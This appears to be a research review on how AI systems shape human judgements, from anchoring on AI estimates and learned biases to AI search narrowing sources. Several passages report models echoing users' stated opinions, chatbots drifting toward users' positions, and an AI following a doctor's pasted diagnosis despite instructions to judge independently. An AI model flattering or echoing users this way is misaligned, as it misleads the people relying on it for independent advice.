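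The effect of social media on society was among the subjects on which GPT-4o-mini was most reliably neutral, so an ordinary assistant would probably not have produced the slant that Jakesch and colleagues built into theirs for their 2023 experiment. On the death penalty, however, the models scored about −0.5 on a scale from −1 (every text opposes it) to 1 (every text supports it), while Democratic voters were almost evenly split. By a similar count of suggested sentences, the slant in the 2023 experiment was at least 0.8, so an ordinary model's lean can be more than half as strong as one built for an experiment.

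Ordinary models also usually follow an opinion stated by the user. When the request specified a side, GPT-4o-mini mostly argued for that side on 167 issues in the positive version and 197 in the negative one. Jakesch and colleagues found the same tendency and needed their second hidden instruction to overcome it. In everyday use, a writer who already has a position will probably get suggestions that support it, and the model's own lean will matter most to people who start writing before they have made up their minds. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

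## Whether people's judgements are pulled toward the AI's answer

People usually move towards an AI system's answer when they see one, though seldom all the way. This often makes them more accurate, because the AI is often right. Researchers therefore have to measure how far people move and work out how far they should have moved.

For numerical judgements, the standard measure of the pull is the *anchoring index*. Researchers ask two groups the same question, show each group a different anchor, and calculate:

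anchoring index = (difference between the groups' average estimates) / (difference between the anchors)

Suppose two groups of homeowners estimate how many weeks a new kitchen will take. One group first sees an AI estimate of 6 weeks, and the other sees 14. The first group's average estimate is 8 weeks, and the second group's is 12. The index is (12 − 8) / (14 − 6), or 0.5. An index of 0 means that the AI estimates made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the groups' averages were as far apart as the two AI estimates.

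For the wheel of fortune described earlier, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Shortform's *The Anchoring Effect* gives a stronger example. People guessed that the tallest redwood was 282 feet high after considering 180 feet, and 844 feet after considering 1,200, for an index of 0.55. To compare different questions fairly, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, set the two anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from people who had seen no anchor.

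Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, tested how much a figure labelled as an AI's shifts people's own estimates. Just before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people, recruited largely through coaches and teams, estimated the chances of winning in football, handball and hockey matches. For some matches, they saw a probability labelled as an AI's or an expert's. The researchers had actually calculated it from betting odds, then raised or lowered it so that the high and low versions were about 15 points apart. People's estimates were 4.75 points higher with the high version than with the low one, or about 32% of that gap. The AI label had slightly more effect than the expert label, but the difference could be due to chance.

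Afterwards, 51 percent of participants said that neither source had been helpful, yet the figures moved those people's estimates by 2.7 points (an index of 0.18). They may not have noticed the influence, or they may have noticed it and still thought the figures were no help.

### When it makes sense to follow the AI

An index above zero doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Someone who has never had a kitchen fitted should give some weight to an estimate based on thousands of kitchens. If the person's estimate and the AI's are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination of the two gives the AI this weight:

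weight on the AI = (person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If both typically miss by 4 weeks, the AI's estimate should get a weight of 16 / (16 + 16), or 0.5. Someone who gives it that weight moves half a week for every week that the estimate changes, so the index is also 0.5 and the homeowners in the example moved the right amount. If the AI typically misses by only 2 weeks, the right weight is 0.8, and they moved too little. If it typically misses by 8 weeks, the right weight is 0.2, and they moved too far.

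The index alone therefore can't distinguish anchoring from sensible use of advice. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) measures anchoring by how often people agree with an AI's prediction. This measure has the same weakness, because agreement also rises when both are right.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a better design, comparing the index for informative anchors with the index for irrelevant ones, though it tests language models instead of people. If people's index were 0.5 for an AI's estimate and 0.36 for a number from a wheel of fortune, most of the movement could have happened even if the AI's estimate had carried no information. Researchers can also make the AI right on some questions and wrong on others, and check whether people follow it mainly when it is right. Another option is to keep the information the same and change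 only the wording.

In the Olympic experiment, the probabilities that Wunderlich and colleagues calculated from the odds predicted the results better than people did without help. The figures people saw on the screen were never far from those probabilities, so people who moved about a third of the way toward them may well have moved too little.

### A bias that people learned from an AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot show that an AI system can amplify a small human error. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 percent of new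 sets.

The bias grew because the answers were inconsistent. When a system can learn little from the faces, it can still match more of its training answers by favouring the more common one. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the system on random answers, 53 percent of which were "more sad", and it called every set sad. When they used correct answers and switched only 3 percent of them, the bias stayed at 3 percent.

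Fifty new people then judged each set, saw the system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7 percent of the cases where the system's answer differed from theirs. People who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer changed theirs about 4 percent of the time. When the answer they saw came from another person, people changed their own in only 11.3 percent of disagreements.

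Most of that gap came from the label. People changed their minds in 31.8 percent of disagreements when the researchers labelled the human answers as an AI's, and in 16.8 percent when they labelled the AI's answers as a person's.

The bias also spread to the answers people gave before seeing the system's. Over 300 trials, the share of these first answers that were "more sad" rose from about 51 percent in the first block to 61 percent in the last. The share hardly changed with human partners.

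Glickman and Sharot accept that learning an AI's bias "can be considered perfectly rational" if people think the AI is better than they are. But this system was right only 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the people whose answers it had learned from. If a person's mistakes and the system's were unrelated, the system would have been right in about 53 percent of their disagreements, so even someone who always deferred to it would have gained very little. People had been told only that the algorithm "was trained to perform the task", so it was reasonable, though wrong, to assume that it did the task well.

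In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They always answered before seeing an algorithm's estimate, which rules out simple copying. When they used an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average, their own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. Another 50 people who used only that algorithm shifted by about 5 points. An accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

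People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large on the researchers' standardised scale. The comparison is rough because it compares an increase in bias with a decrease in error, but it suggests that people are worse at recognising an AI's influence when that influence is bad for them.

AI output can also shift judgements about people. In a third experiment, participants briefly saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed white men. Asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 percent of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

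The direction of the pull depends on what the AI recommends. In Allan, Azcona and colleagues' *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), 782 people chose character traits to fit strangers' faces, with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while those that contradicted the stereotypes had less influence but still reversed people's usual bias.

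### Right answers lost to a striking detail

An AI can also mislead people with correct facts by making one consideration stand out too much. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) call this "rhetorical misalignment" in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They define it as the gap between the decisions people make after reading an AI's text and those they would make if they used the same information rationally.

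In one experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. They then read an analysis by one of eight AI models and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, but on average across the models, 2.8 percent of answers changed from right to wrong.

One question described a patient who had earwax but could hear well. The AI's analysis included this, along with a statement that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". A participant who had answered correctly changed their answer because of that possibility. The statement gave a remote risk more weight than the case justified, even though it wasn't false.

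The overall gain of almost 12 points reflects useful influence, but some people who started with the right answer abandoned it. When the model's answer was wrong, 10.3 percent of them did so, which may reflect only ordinary trust in a mistaken source. When the model's answer was right, 5.6 percent still did. These cases are better evidence of distortion, because the analysis supported the answer they gave up.

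Even that 5.6 percent is probably an overestimate. The experiment had no group that reconsidered the questions without an AI, and people in the face task changed about 4 percent of their answers with no outside influence. Participants also explained their changes only after learning the correct answer, so some may have blamed a phrase in the analysis for a guess.

People showed some ability to tell good analyses from bad ones. They corrected 36.4 percent of their wrong answers when the model was right and 17.4 percent when it was wrong. If they had simply deferred to the model, they would hardly ever have reached the right answer after reading an analysis that argued for a wrong one.

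To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues had the models present the same facts. They then used another model to simulate two readers, one reasoning by the rules of probability and the other with common human biases. With text from GPT-5.1, the two readers chose different answers in 1.1 percent of cases. With text from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, they differed in 14.6 percent, and the biased reader was less accurate. This method controls the information much better than the human experiment did, but a language model told to act biased may not make the same mistakes as doctors.

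### Too much trust and too little

Radiologists can follow wrong advice even when they have the mammogram in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

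| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The everyday risk is probably lower than in this experiment, because the researchers first taught the radiologists to trust the system and then made it wrong 30 percent of the time.

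Other doctors trust AI too little. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors could list three possible diagnoses for each difficult kidney case. They included the right one in 37.2 percent of cases without AI and 57.5 percent with it. The AI's own list included it in 77.1 percent, so the doctors would have done much better by copying that list. They seldom dropped a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestions.

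AI advice may also stop people from admitting ignorance. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7 percent. Payment also made them override the advice more often, and their accuracy improved.

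Some deference to AI may be a way to avoid effort, since people deferred less when they were rewarded for accuracy. If they had deferred only because it gave them the best chance of being right, the reward would have given them no reason to defer less. The result also differs from classic anchoring, which according to *Anchoring Revisited* doesn't depend on motivation.

### Answering before or after seeing the AI's answer

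Experiments with professionals give only mixed support to the idea that people can guard against anchoring by making up their minds before they consult AI, as Naaman does before he writes with it.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right, so answering first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

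*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found the opposite pattern in 82 cases of rare hormonal and metabolic disease. Five specialists diagnosed cases before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Their final diagnoses correlated with the AI's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for six other doctors who saw the AI's output alongside the case from the start. The two groups were about equally accurate.

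With only 11 doctors, and trainees in just one of the groups, this could easily be a difference between individuals. Another plausible explanation is that doctors who return to a case they have already studied may concentrate on the AI's answer because it is the only new information, while doctors who get everything at once have to divide their attention.

The largest of these experiments found little difference between the two orders. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult an AI either before or after making their own assessment. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent. Those who saw it second scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing it. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's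 opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, or slightly better, so resisting its advice in this trial would usually have been a mistake. Answering before seeing the AI's opinion should help more when the AI is weaker than the person.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking AI for a second opinion. Doctors in the second group pasted their own assessment into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but Everett and colleagues found signs that its answers followed the doctor's anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines eight models and finds that a doctor's reasoning can make the AI's advice better or worse. A doctor who shares a mistaken diagnosis may therefore get back what looks like independent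 support for it. The AI's opinion is more independent when people form their own view first and keep it out of the chat until the AI has answered.

### Fixation on an AI's ideas

The pull can also affect open-ended work, which has no single answer to move towards. The most direct test would be to repeat the classic fixation experiments with an AI-generated sketch and count how many designers copy its deliberate flaw. The experiments on AI and timing have instead measured variety, which is only indirect evidence of fixation.

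MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a study by Salas and Hosanagar based on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. People used AI to think of captions, to choose among captions they had written themselves, to do both, or not at all. Captions were less varied when AI supplied ideas. When people used AI only to choose, their captions were about as varied as those of people working without it.

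Hosanagar and Ahn found a similar pattern in story writing. The stories were most alike when AI led the writing and people only approved the result. They were somewhat more varied when people and AI worked together throughout. When people came up with the ideas and AI wrote the draft, the stories were almost as varied as those written without AI.

Fixation would produce this result, since an early idea can block others. But so would a simple preference for the AI's suggestions, even if people could easily think of alternatives. Researchers could test this by taking the AI away and asking each person for more ideas. Struggling to think of ideas outside the AI's theme would suggest fixation rather than preference.

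It is also unclear whether having one's own ideas first protects variety. Doing so made no difference in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, but people there could still add ChatGPT's suggestions afterwards. People who used AI only to choose a caption never received any ideas from it, so their captions may have stayed varied because they had no AI ideas to copy, rather than because they started on their own.

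## Whether AI search narrows what people find out

The doctors and radiologists in those experiments already had the evidence, but people who search are still collecting it. A search tool can therefore influence them before they have anything to judge.

People who use AI search could see a narrower range of information, ask narrower questions, or come to hold narrower beliefs. These don't always happen together. A tool can show less without changing anyone's mind, and people can ask such one-sided questions that even a balanced tool mostly confirms what they already think.

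### What AI search shows

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 11,000 real Google queries: ordinary Google Search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries Google shows with its links), Perplexity, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with and without web search.

The researchers listed the 100 websites that each system cited most. GPT-4o mini with search had 40 of its top 100 in common with ordinary Google, and AI Overviews had 81. The researchers report these as overlaps of 25 and 68 percent, dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number of different sites across the two. GPT-4o mini typically cited three sources, while a page of Google results has nine or ten links. It relied heavily on encyclopedias and used almost nothing from social media and forums, which supplied 13 percent of Google's links.

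Huang and colleagues call this an "answer bubble", because different systems answer the same question from different sources and users have no easy way to tell. This is almost the opposite of homogenization. If half a town uses ChatGPT and the other half uses Google, the town draws on more websites than if everyone used Google. The systems may still reach the same conclusions, but the researchers did not test this.

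A summary's citations can also make it look broader than it is. Huang and colleagues split the summaries into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate what share of the statements each cited page supported. In AI Overviews, that share was 22 percentage points lower for pages from social media and forums than for the average page cited in the same summary. A reader who sees Reddit among the sources may wrongly assume that the summary reflects what people on Reddit think.

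The study's claim about overconfident wording is weaker. Tentative words such as "perhaps" made up 2.5 percent of GPT-4o mini's answers without search, 1.5 percent with search, and 1.0 percent of AI Overviews. The researchers conclude that search removes signs of caution and preserves signs of confidence. But words of certainty such as "always" also fell, from 1.0 percent without search to 0.7 percent with search and 0.5 percent in AI Overviews. These figures also compare AI answers with each other, so they can't show that a summary sounds more certain than the web pages it draws on.

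*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared AI Overviews with ordinary Google results, using 2.8 million sets of results from 243 countries. It used embeddings to measure how much the sentences in a summary differed from one another, and did the same for the text snippets on the first page of links. The summaries were less varied on every kind of topic. The gap grew when a program reworded both the summaries and the snippets, so style doesn't seem to explain it. The summaries also linked more often to the 1,000 busiest websites and less often to small ones.

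A readable summary loses some variety because its sentences have to follow from one another, unlike ten separate snippets. The comparison also treats the summary as a replacement for the links, but Google shows both, and someone who reads both sees at least as much as someone who reads only the links.

Aral and colleagues also found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning websites, more centrist and right-leaning ones, and more low-credibility ones. However, the researchers had ratings for only about a fifth of the websites, and they counted medium credibility as low.

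How much an AI summary narrows what people see depends partly on whether they still open the links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in those summaries in only 1 percent of visits. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need little reading anyway, so the summaries may not have caused the difference.

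*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomised experiment on people's real Google searches, suggests that AI Overviews reduce clicks. According to PPC Land, the 1,065 participants clicked on ordinary results 39.8 percent less often when Google showed an AI Overview. They were no more satisfied with their searches. People therefore visit fewer websites, though they don't necessarily learn less, since the summary may contain the fact they wanted.

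### How people's own questions narrow the answers

A search engine can also give people a one-sided answer because they asked a one-sided question. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments with nearly 10,000 people. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term to find out more. They tended to write terms about benefits if they thought it was healthy and about risks if they thought it was unhealthy. Only 8 percent said they were trying to confirm what they already believed.

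The tendency was modest, with a correlation of 0.34, so people's beliefs accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in their search terms. It was even weaker when the researchers chose the subjects, such as bitcoin or crime rates. On those subjects, between 9 and 34 percent of the search terms leaned toward one side or the other.

Leung and Urminsky randomly gave people opposite, one-sided terms to type into Google, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' opinions differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the subject. The search results caused this difference, not the wording of the search, because when other people received different terms for caffeine but all saw the same results, their opinions did not differ.

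The researchers repeated the experiment with answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but opinions on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy still differed by about half a standard deviation. This gap was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy, larger for crime rates and about the same for gas prices. On this evidence, a chatbot is not consistently better or worse than a list of links at countering the effect of a one-sided question.

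Assigning people opposite search terms exaggerates what happens in ordinary searches, since most people choose less extreme terms. In a more natural test, 751 people looked up the health effects of caffeine. Some chose their own search term, and the rest used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who chose their own, a one-point difference in opinion between two people shrank to 0.64 points on average, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the shared term. One-sided searching therefore preserved some of the disagreement, but more than half of the original difference remained even after a balanced search.

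Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people ask more one-sided questions when they search by talking to a chatbot. They had 115 Americans look into a political question, such as whether the government should cancel student debt. Some used an ordinary search page and others a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the same 47 documents. The researchers scored each person's one-sidedness as the percentage of their queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that opposed it. The average score was 1.5 points with the search page and 15 to 16 points with the chatbot. People made about three and a half queries each, so the gap between the groups is roughly half a query per person.

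One likely reason is that people write to a chatbot in full sentences, which leaves more room for opinion than a few keywords. One person began a question about student debt by calling American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

The one-sided questions had little immediate effect. People's opinions hardly changed with either tool, and the essays they wrote afterwards were equally one-sided whichever tool they had used. But when they later rated two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favoured their own side more. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement with the article on their own side 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than with the other, compared with 0.8 points among people who had used the search page.

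People using the search page were selective about which articles they opened, averaging 4.5 that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. A chatbot user doesn't have to choose which articles to open, so switching to a chatbot may partly shift the bias from the articles people open to the questions they ask.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot towards each person's existing view. The score for one-sided questions was 43 points, compared with 16 for the neutral chatbot. People did not rate the slanted chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one. They did notice when it was slanted against them, but this made their questions hardly any more balanced. In the 2023 co-writing experiment, people were also worst at spotting a slant that matched their own views.

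A chatbot's answers might also drift towards the user's slant as the conversation goes on. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people debate chatbots set up to argue against them. The participants barely changed their minds, while the chatbots moved towards the participants' positions. Someone who asks a search chatbot a series of leading questions may see something similar, though the study tested debate rather than search.

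### How a summary changes what people believe

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the summary separately from the effect of the question. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a subject had the same 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most people also saw a 100-word AI summary of only the benefits or only the harms, and everything in it came from the results.

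The summaries of benefits made people's attitudes 0.25 standard deviations more favourable, and the summaries of harms made them 0.27 less favourable. That is about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, close to the effect of the slanted writing assistant in the 2023 experiment. The summaries added no facts, and the case for the other side was still on the page, so the effect came from which facts the summaries repeated and emphasized. People spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary, which suggests that those who saw one read less of the results.

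A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, consistent with anchoring. The difference was clearer for summaries of harms than for summaries of benefits. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to eat or drink, or on which policies they supported. Summaries of harms shifted those intentions and policy views by a little over 0.2 standard deviations in either position, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on them.

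Summaries of benefits had a larger effect on people who knew little about the subject. Both kinds of summary had a larger effect on people who generally trusted AI, at least on some measures.

Real search engines don't normally tell a model to leave out one side, so these summaries were probably more slanted than most. But a one-sided question can produce a similar result. Aral and colleagues mention a Google search for "beneficial effects of nicotine", where the AI's list of benefits included better mood and concentration. Someone who already thinks nicotine is good for them is more likely to word the search that way.

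The participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment hadn't chosen their subject, couldn't click on anything and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. People who search to make a decision might read more carefully, but they might also be more inclined to accept an answer to their own question.

### An experiment in which readers covered more topics

The best evidence against the idea that AI search narrows what people find out comes from an experiment on the Washington Post's website, analysed by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. The newspaper ran the experiment for 38 days in October and November 2024, with 37,561 readers. When readers searched the archive, some got an ordinary list of articles, and the others got the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

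The researchers used a program to sort the newspaper's articles into 58 topics. They then calculated each reader's *effective number of topics*, which takes account of how evenly a person's reading is spread:

effective number of topics = e^H, where H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of a person's reading on each topic, and Σ means adding up over all topics. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4. Someone who spends half their reading on one topic and a quarter on each of two others scores 2.8 rather than 3, because their reading is uneven.

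With AI answers, the average rose from 4.58 to 5.55 topics. Readers also got 69 percent more information on the 14 most widely read topics, and the share who got any item mainly about one of these topics rose from 37 to 55 percent. At the same time, the ten most popular topics made up a smaller part of what the whole group read.

Readers covered a wider range of topics and also had more in common. The public's attention can become more varied and less fragmented at the same time. Suppose one person reads only about elections and another only about football. If both also see an answer about flu vaccines, each covers more topics, and they now have one in common.

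These gains depend on how AI answers are counted. They supplied 98 percent of the increase in information on widely read topics. Lee and colleagues counted every answer that appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it, and gave each one the same weight as a whole article. When they halved that weight, the increase fell from 69 to about 35 percent, and the gain in topics fell from 0.97 to 0.61. Readers with AI answers got only 14 percent more words. They spent about a minute longer on search pages, though, so they probably read at least some of the answers.

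The researchers also had to infer each answer's topics, which they did by averaging the topics of the articles it cited. An answer that cited five articles was therefore credited with the topics of all five, even if it relied mostly on one. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. But when the researchers inferred the topics from the text of the answers instead, the range of topics increased by even more. A short text can be hard to assign to a topic, so the larger figure may be less reliable, but the increase doesn't depend on the citations.

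The articles that readers opened covered about the same range of topics with AI answers as without them. The averages were 4.61 and 4.58, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of readers who opened an article on a widely read topic fell slightly with AI answers, from 36.9 to 35.1 percent. The AI answers therefore broadened what appeared on readers' screens without changing how many topics each reader chose to read about in full. This still counts against the fear that AI search narrows what people find out.

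The newspaper did the random assignment itself and did not disclose exactly how. The two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this changed the results little.

### Topics, sources and viewpoints

The Washington Post result seems to contradict much of the other evidence because the studies measured different kinds of diversity, and one kind can rise while the others fall. *Topic diversity* is the range of subjects a person reads about, *source diversity* is the range of publishers or websites the information comes from, and *viewpoint diversity* is the range of positions on the same question.

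Suppose a town is about to vote on adding fluoride to its water. Without AI, a resident opens two articles about tooth decay, one from a newspaper that supports fluoride and one from a campaign group that opposes it. With AI, the resident reads a summary of a single encyclopedia entry, which covers tooth decay, the cost and the law, and favours fluoride throughout.

| | Two articles | AI summary |
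|---|---|---|
| Topics | 1 | 3 |
| Sources | 2 | 1 |
| Viewpoints | 2 | 1 |

AI broadened the range of topics the resident read about but narrowed the range of sources and viewpoints, so whether a study found broadening or narrowing would depend on which of these it measured.

Lee and colleagues measured the range of topics. They could not measure the range of publishers because every article came from one newspaper, and they acknowledge that people could read about more topics while depending on fewer publishers. Huang and colleagues, and Aral and colleagues, examined which websites AI systems cite. The experiments with one-sided search terms and one-sided summaries were mainly about viewpoints, which nobody measured at the Washington Post. A reader there could have gone from four topics to five and still have seen only one side of each.

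The studies also differ in whether the summary replaced other reading or added to it, which matters because a summary is much more likely to narrow what people see if they read nothing else. At the Washington Post, readers opened fewer articles per search but searched 29 percent more often, so each reader opened about 5 percent more articles overall. After 14 percent of searches, the next thing they opened was an article cited in the AI answer. On Google, people opened a cited source in about 1 percent of visits, and AI Overviews reduced clicks on the ordinary links by about 40 percent.

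The case for narrowing is therefore strongest for sources on the open web, where people visit fewer sites and summaries favour the biggest ones. It is weakest for topics, where the largest experiment found the opposite. For viewpoints, the effect seems to depend heavily on the question, and there is less evidence about whether AI narrows them more than an ordinary search engine would.

### Showing people broader results

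If one-sided questions are part of the problem, a search tool could help by answering a broader question than the one people asked. Leung and Urminsky tested this with their own search engine. In one version of the test, 770 people looked up how thinking ability changes with age. Some saw Google's results for their own search term, while the others saw a mixture of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mixture had a more positive view of these changes afterwards (3.88 compared with 3.28 on the researchers' scale).

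The researchers then tried the same idea with a chatbot and 793 people. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT and was told to give either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced one with several perspectives, in about 250 words. Opinions averaged 3.40 with the first version and 3.98 with the second. In both experiments, people found the broader answers just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, so a company might offer them without annoying its users.

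Relying on users to correct the problem worked less well. In an experiment with 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between what people believed before and afterwards. When people were asked before searching to consider what the opposite search term might have led them to believe, the difference between those assigned to look up caffeine's benefits and those assigned to look up its risks fell by only about half, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

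Leung and Urminsky noticed that the AI search in Microsoft's Bing sometimes made a similar change on its own, such as broadening "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before answering. Even so, people's opinions about caffeine still depended on how they had worded the search.

Broader search results changed people's opinions in the experiments, which isn't quite the same as making people more open to changing them. The earlier caffeine experiment is better evidence of openness, because a balanced search term slightly weakened the link between people's old and new opinions. Leung and Urminsky also caution that their findings may not apply to subjects people have strong views about.

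A balanced answer also isn't always more accurate. If most of the evidence on ageing and thinking ability supports one side, a chatbot that gives both sides equal space will mislead people. The experiments did not test whether anyone's opinion had moved closer to the truth. The researchers note that broader results could also expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed. And someone who wants to know when the Eiffel Tower opens doesn't need a range of perspectives. One solution is to let people choose when they want broader results. In a survey of 101 people, 84 percent said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though the survey didn't test how often they would press it.

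## How long the effects last and what reduces them

Some of AI's influence seems to last after people stop using it, so a team may not recover its variety of ideas by working without AI for an afternoon. However, few researchers have tested people again after taking the tool away.

### What remains when the tool is gone

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the longest follow-up on ideas, a month-long study of 61 university students. Everyone worked alone on day 1. Then 31 of the students did creative tasks with ChatGPT from day 2 to day 6, while the other 30 continued alone. Nobody had ChatGPT on days 7 and 30. One task gave students three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object.

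The students who used ChatGPT scored clearly higher for novelty only while they had it. Raters scored each idea, and on day 6 the students' total scores averaged 39.8 in the ChatGPT group and 14.8 in the group without it. On day 7, when the ChatGPT group no longer had the tool, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The similarity of ideas within each group followed a different pattern.

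| | Worked alone throughout | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

On day 30, the gap between the groups was 0.06, a little under half the average gap while students were using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sameness persists, but the day-30 result comes from a single test of listing uses for a sponge. The gap was also twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, when a fading habit should have made it smaller. Each student's ideas appear in many of the pairs, so chance may explain more of the difference than the reported significance suggests. Students may also have used ChatGPT between day 7 and day 30, and those who had practised with it might have used it more.

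Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, tested many more people but over a much shorter time. In one experiment, 460 people thought of uses for three objects, spending two minutes on each. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, and others saw seven strategies for thinking of ideas, such as combining the object with something else. They then played the video game Snake for a minute and thought of uses for a new object without AI.

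People who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas for the last object than people who had never had AI help. Their ideas were also more alike, both within each person's own set and across the group. Seeing lists of ideas had no detectable lasting effect, but it hadn't made the group's ideas more alike in the first place, so there was little similarity that could have lasted.

A strategy may carry over more easily than an idea because it applies to more things. An idea for using a tyre is little help with a bottle, but the strategy of combining an object with something else applies to both. If so, AI help with how to approach a problem could affect people for longer than AI help with the answer.

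In the second experiment, 640 people worked on word puzzles. Given "shelf", "log" and "worm", for example, they had to find "book", which goes with all three. When people later worked on their own, those who had practised with AI hints had a solve rate 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had practised without AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had been given answers did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The hints took longer to read than the answers, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the people given hints may just have been more tired.

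De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effects last in the studies they pooled. They told Dolan that using AI may have a "rub-off" effect on how people think afterwards, but they consider this tentative because few of the studies tested it.

There is slightly better evidence that changes of opinion fade. In Velez and colleagues' side test, the effect of a slanted chatbot on opinions shrank by about two-fifths in three weeks. At that rate, it would halve about every four weeks and almost disappear within a year. But if someone uses the same chatbot every day, the effect has no time to fade.

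Very few experiments last more than a few weeks. Velez and colleagues' covert campaign lasted eight weeks, but it concerned political opinions. The students in Liu and colleagues' study used ChatGPT for only five days. Nobody has tested how years of daily AI use affect the ideas people come up with on their own.

### Whether the effects build up

The models also change during those years. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) notes that research on sameness has examined particular models at a single point in time, so it is unclear whether the problem will shrink or compound as models improve.

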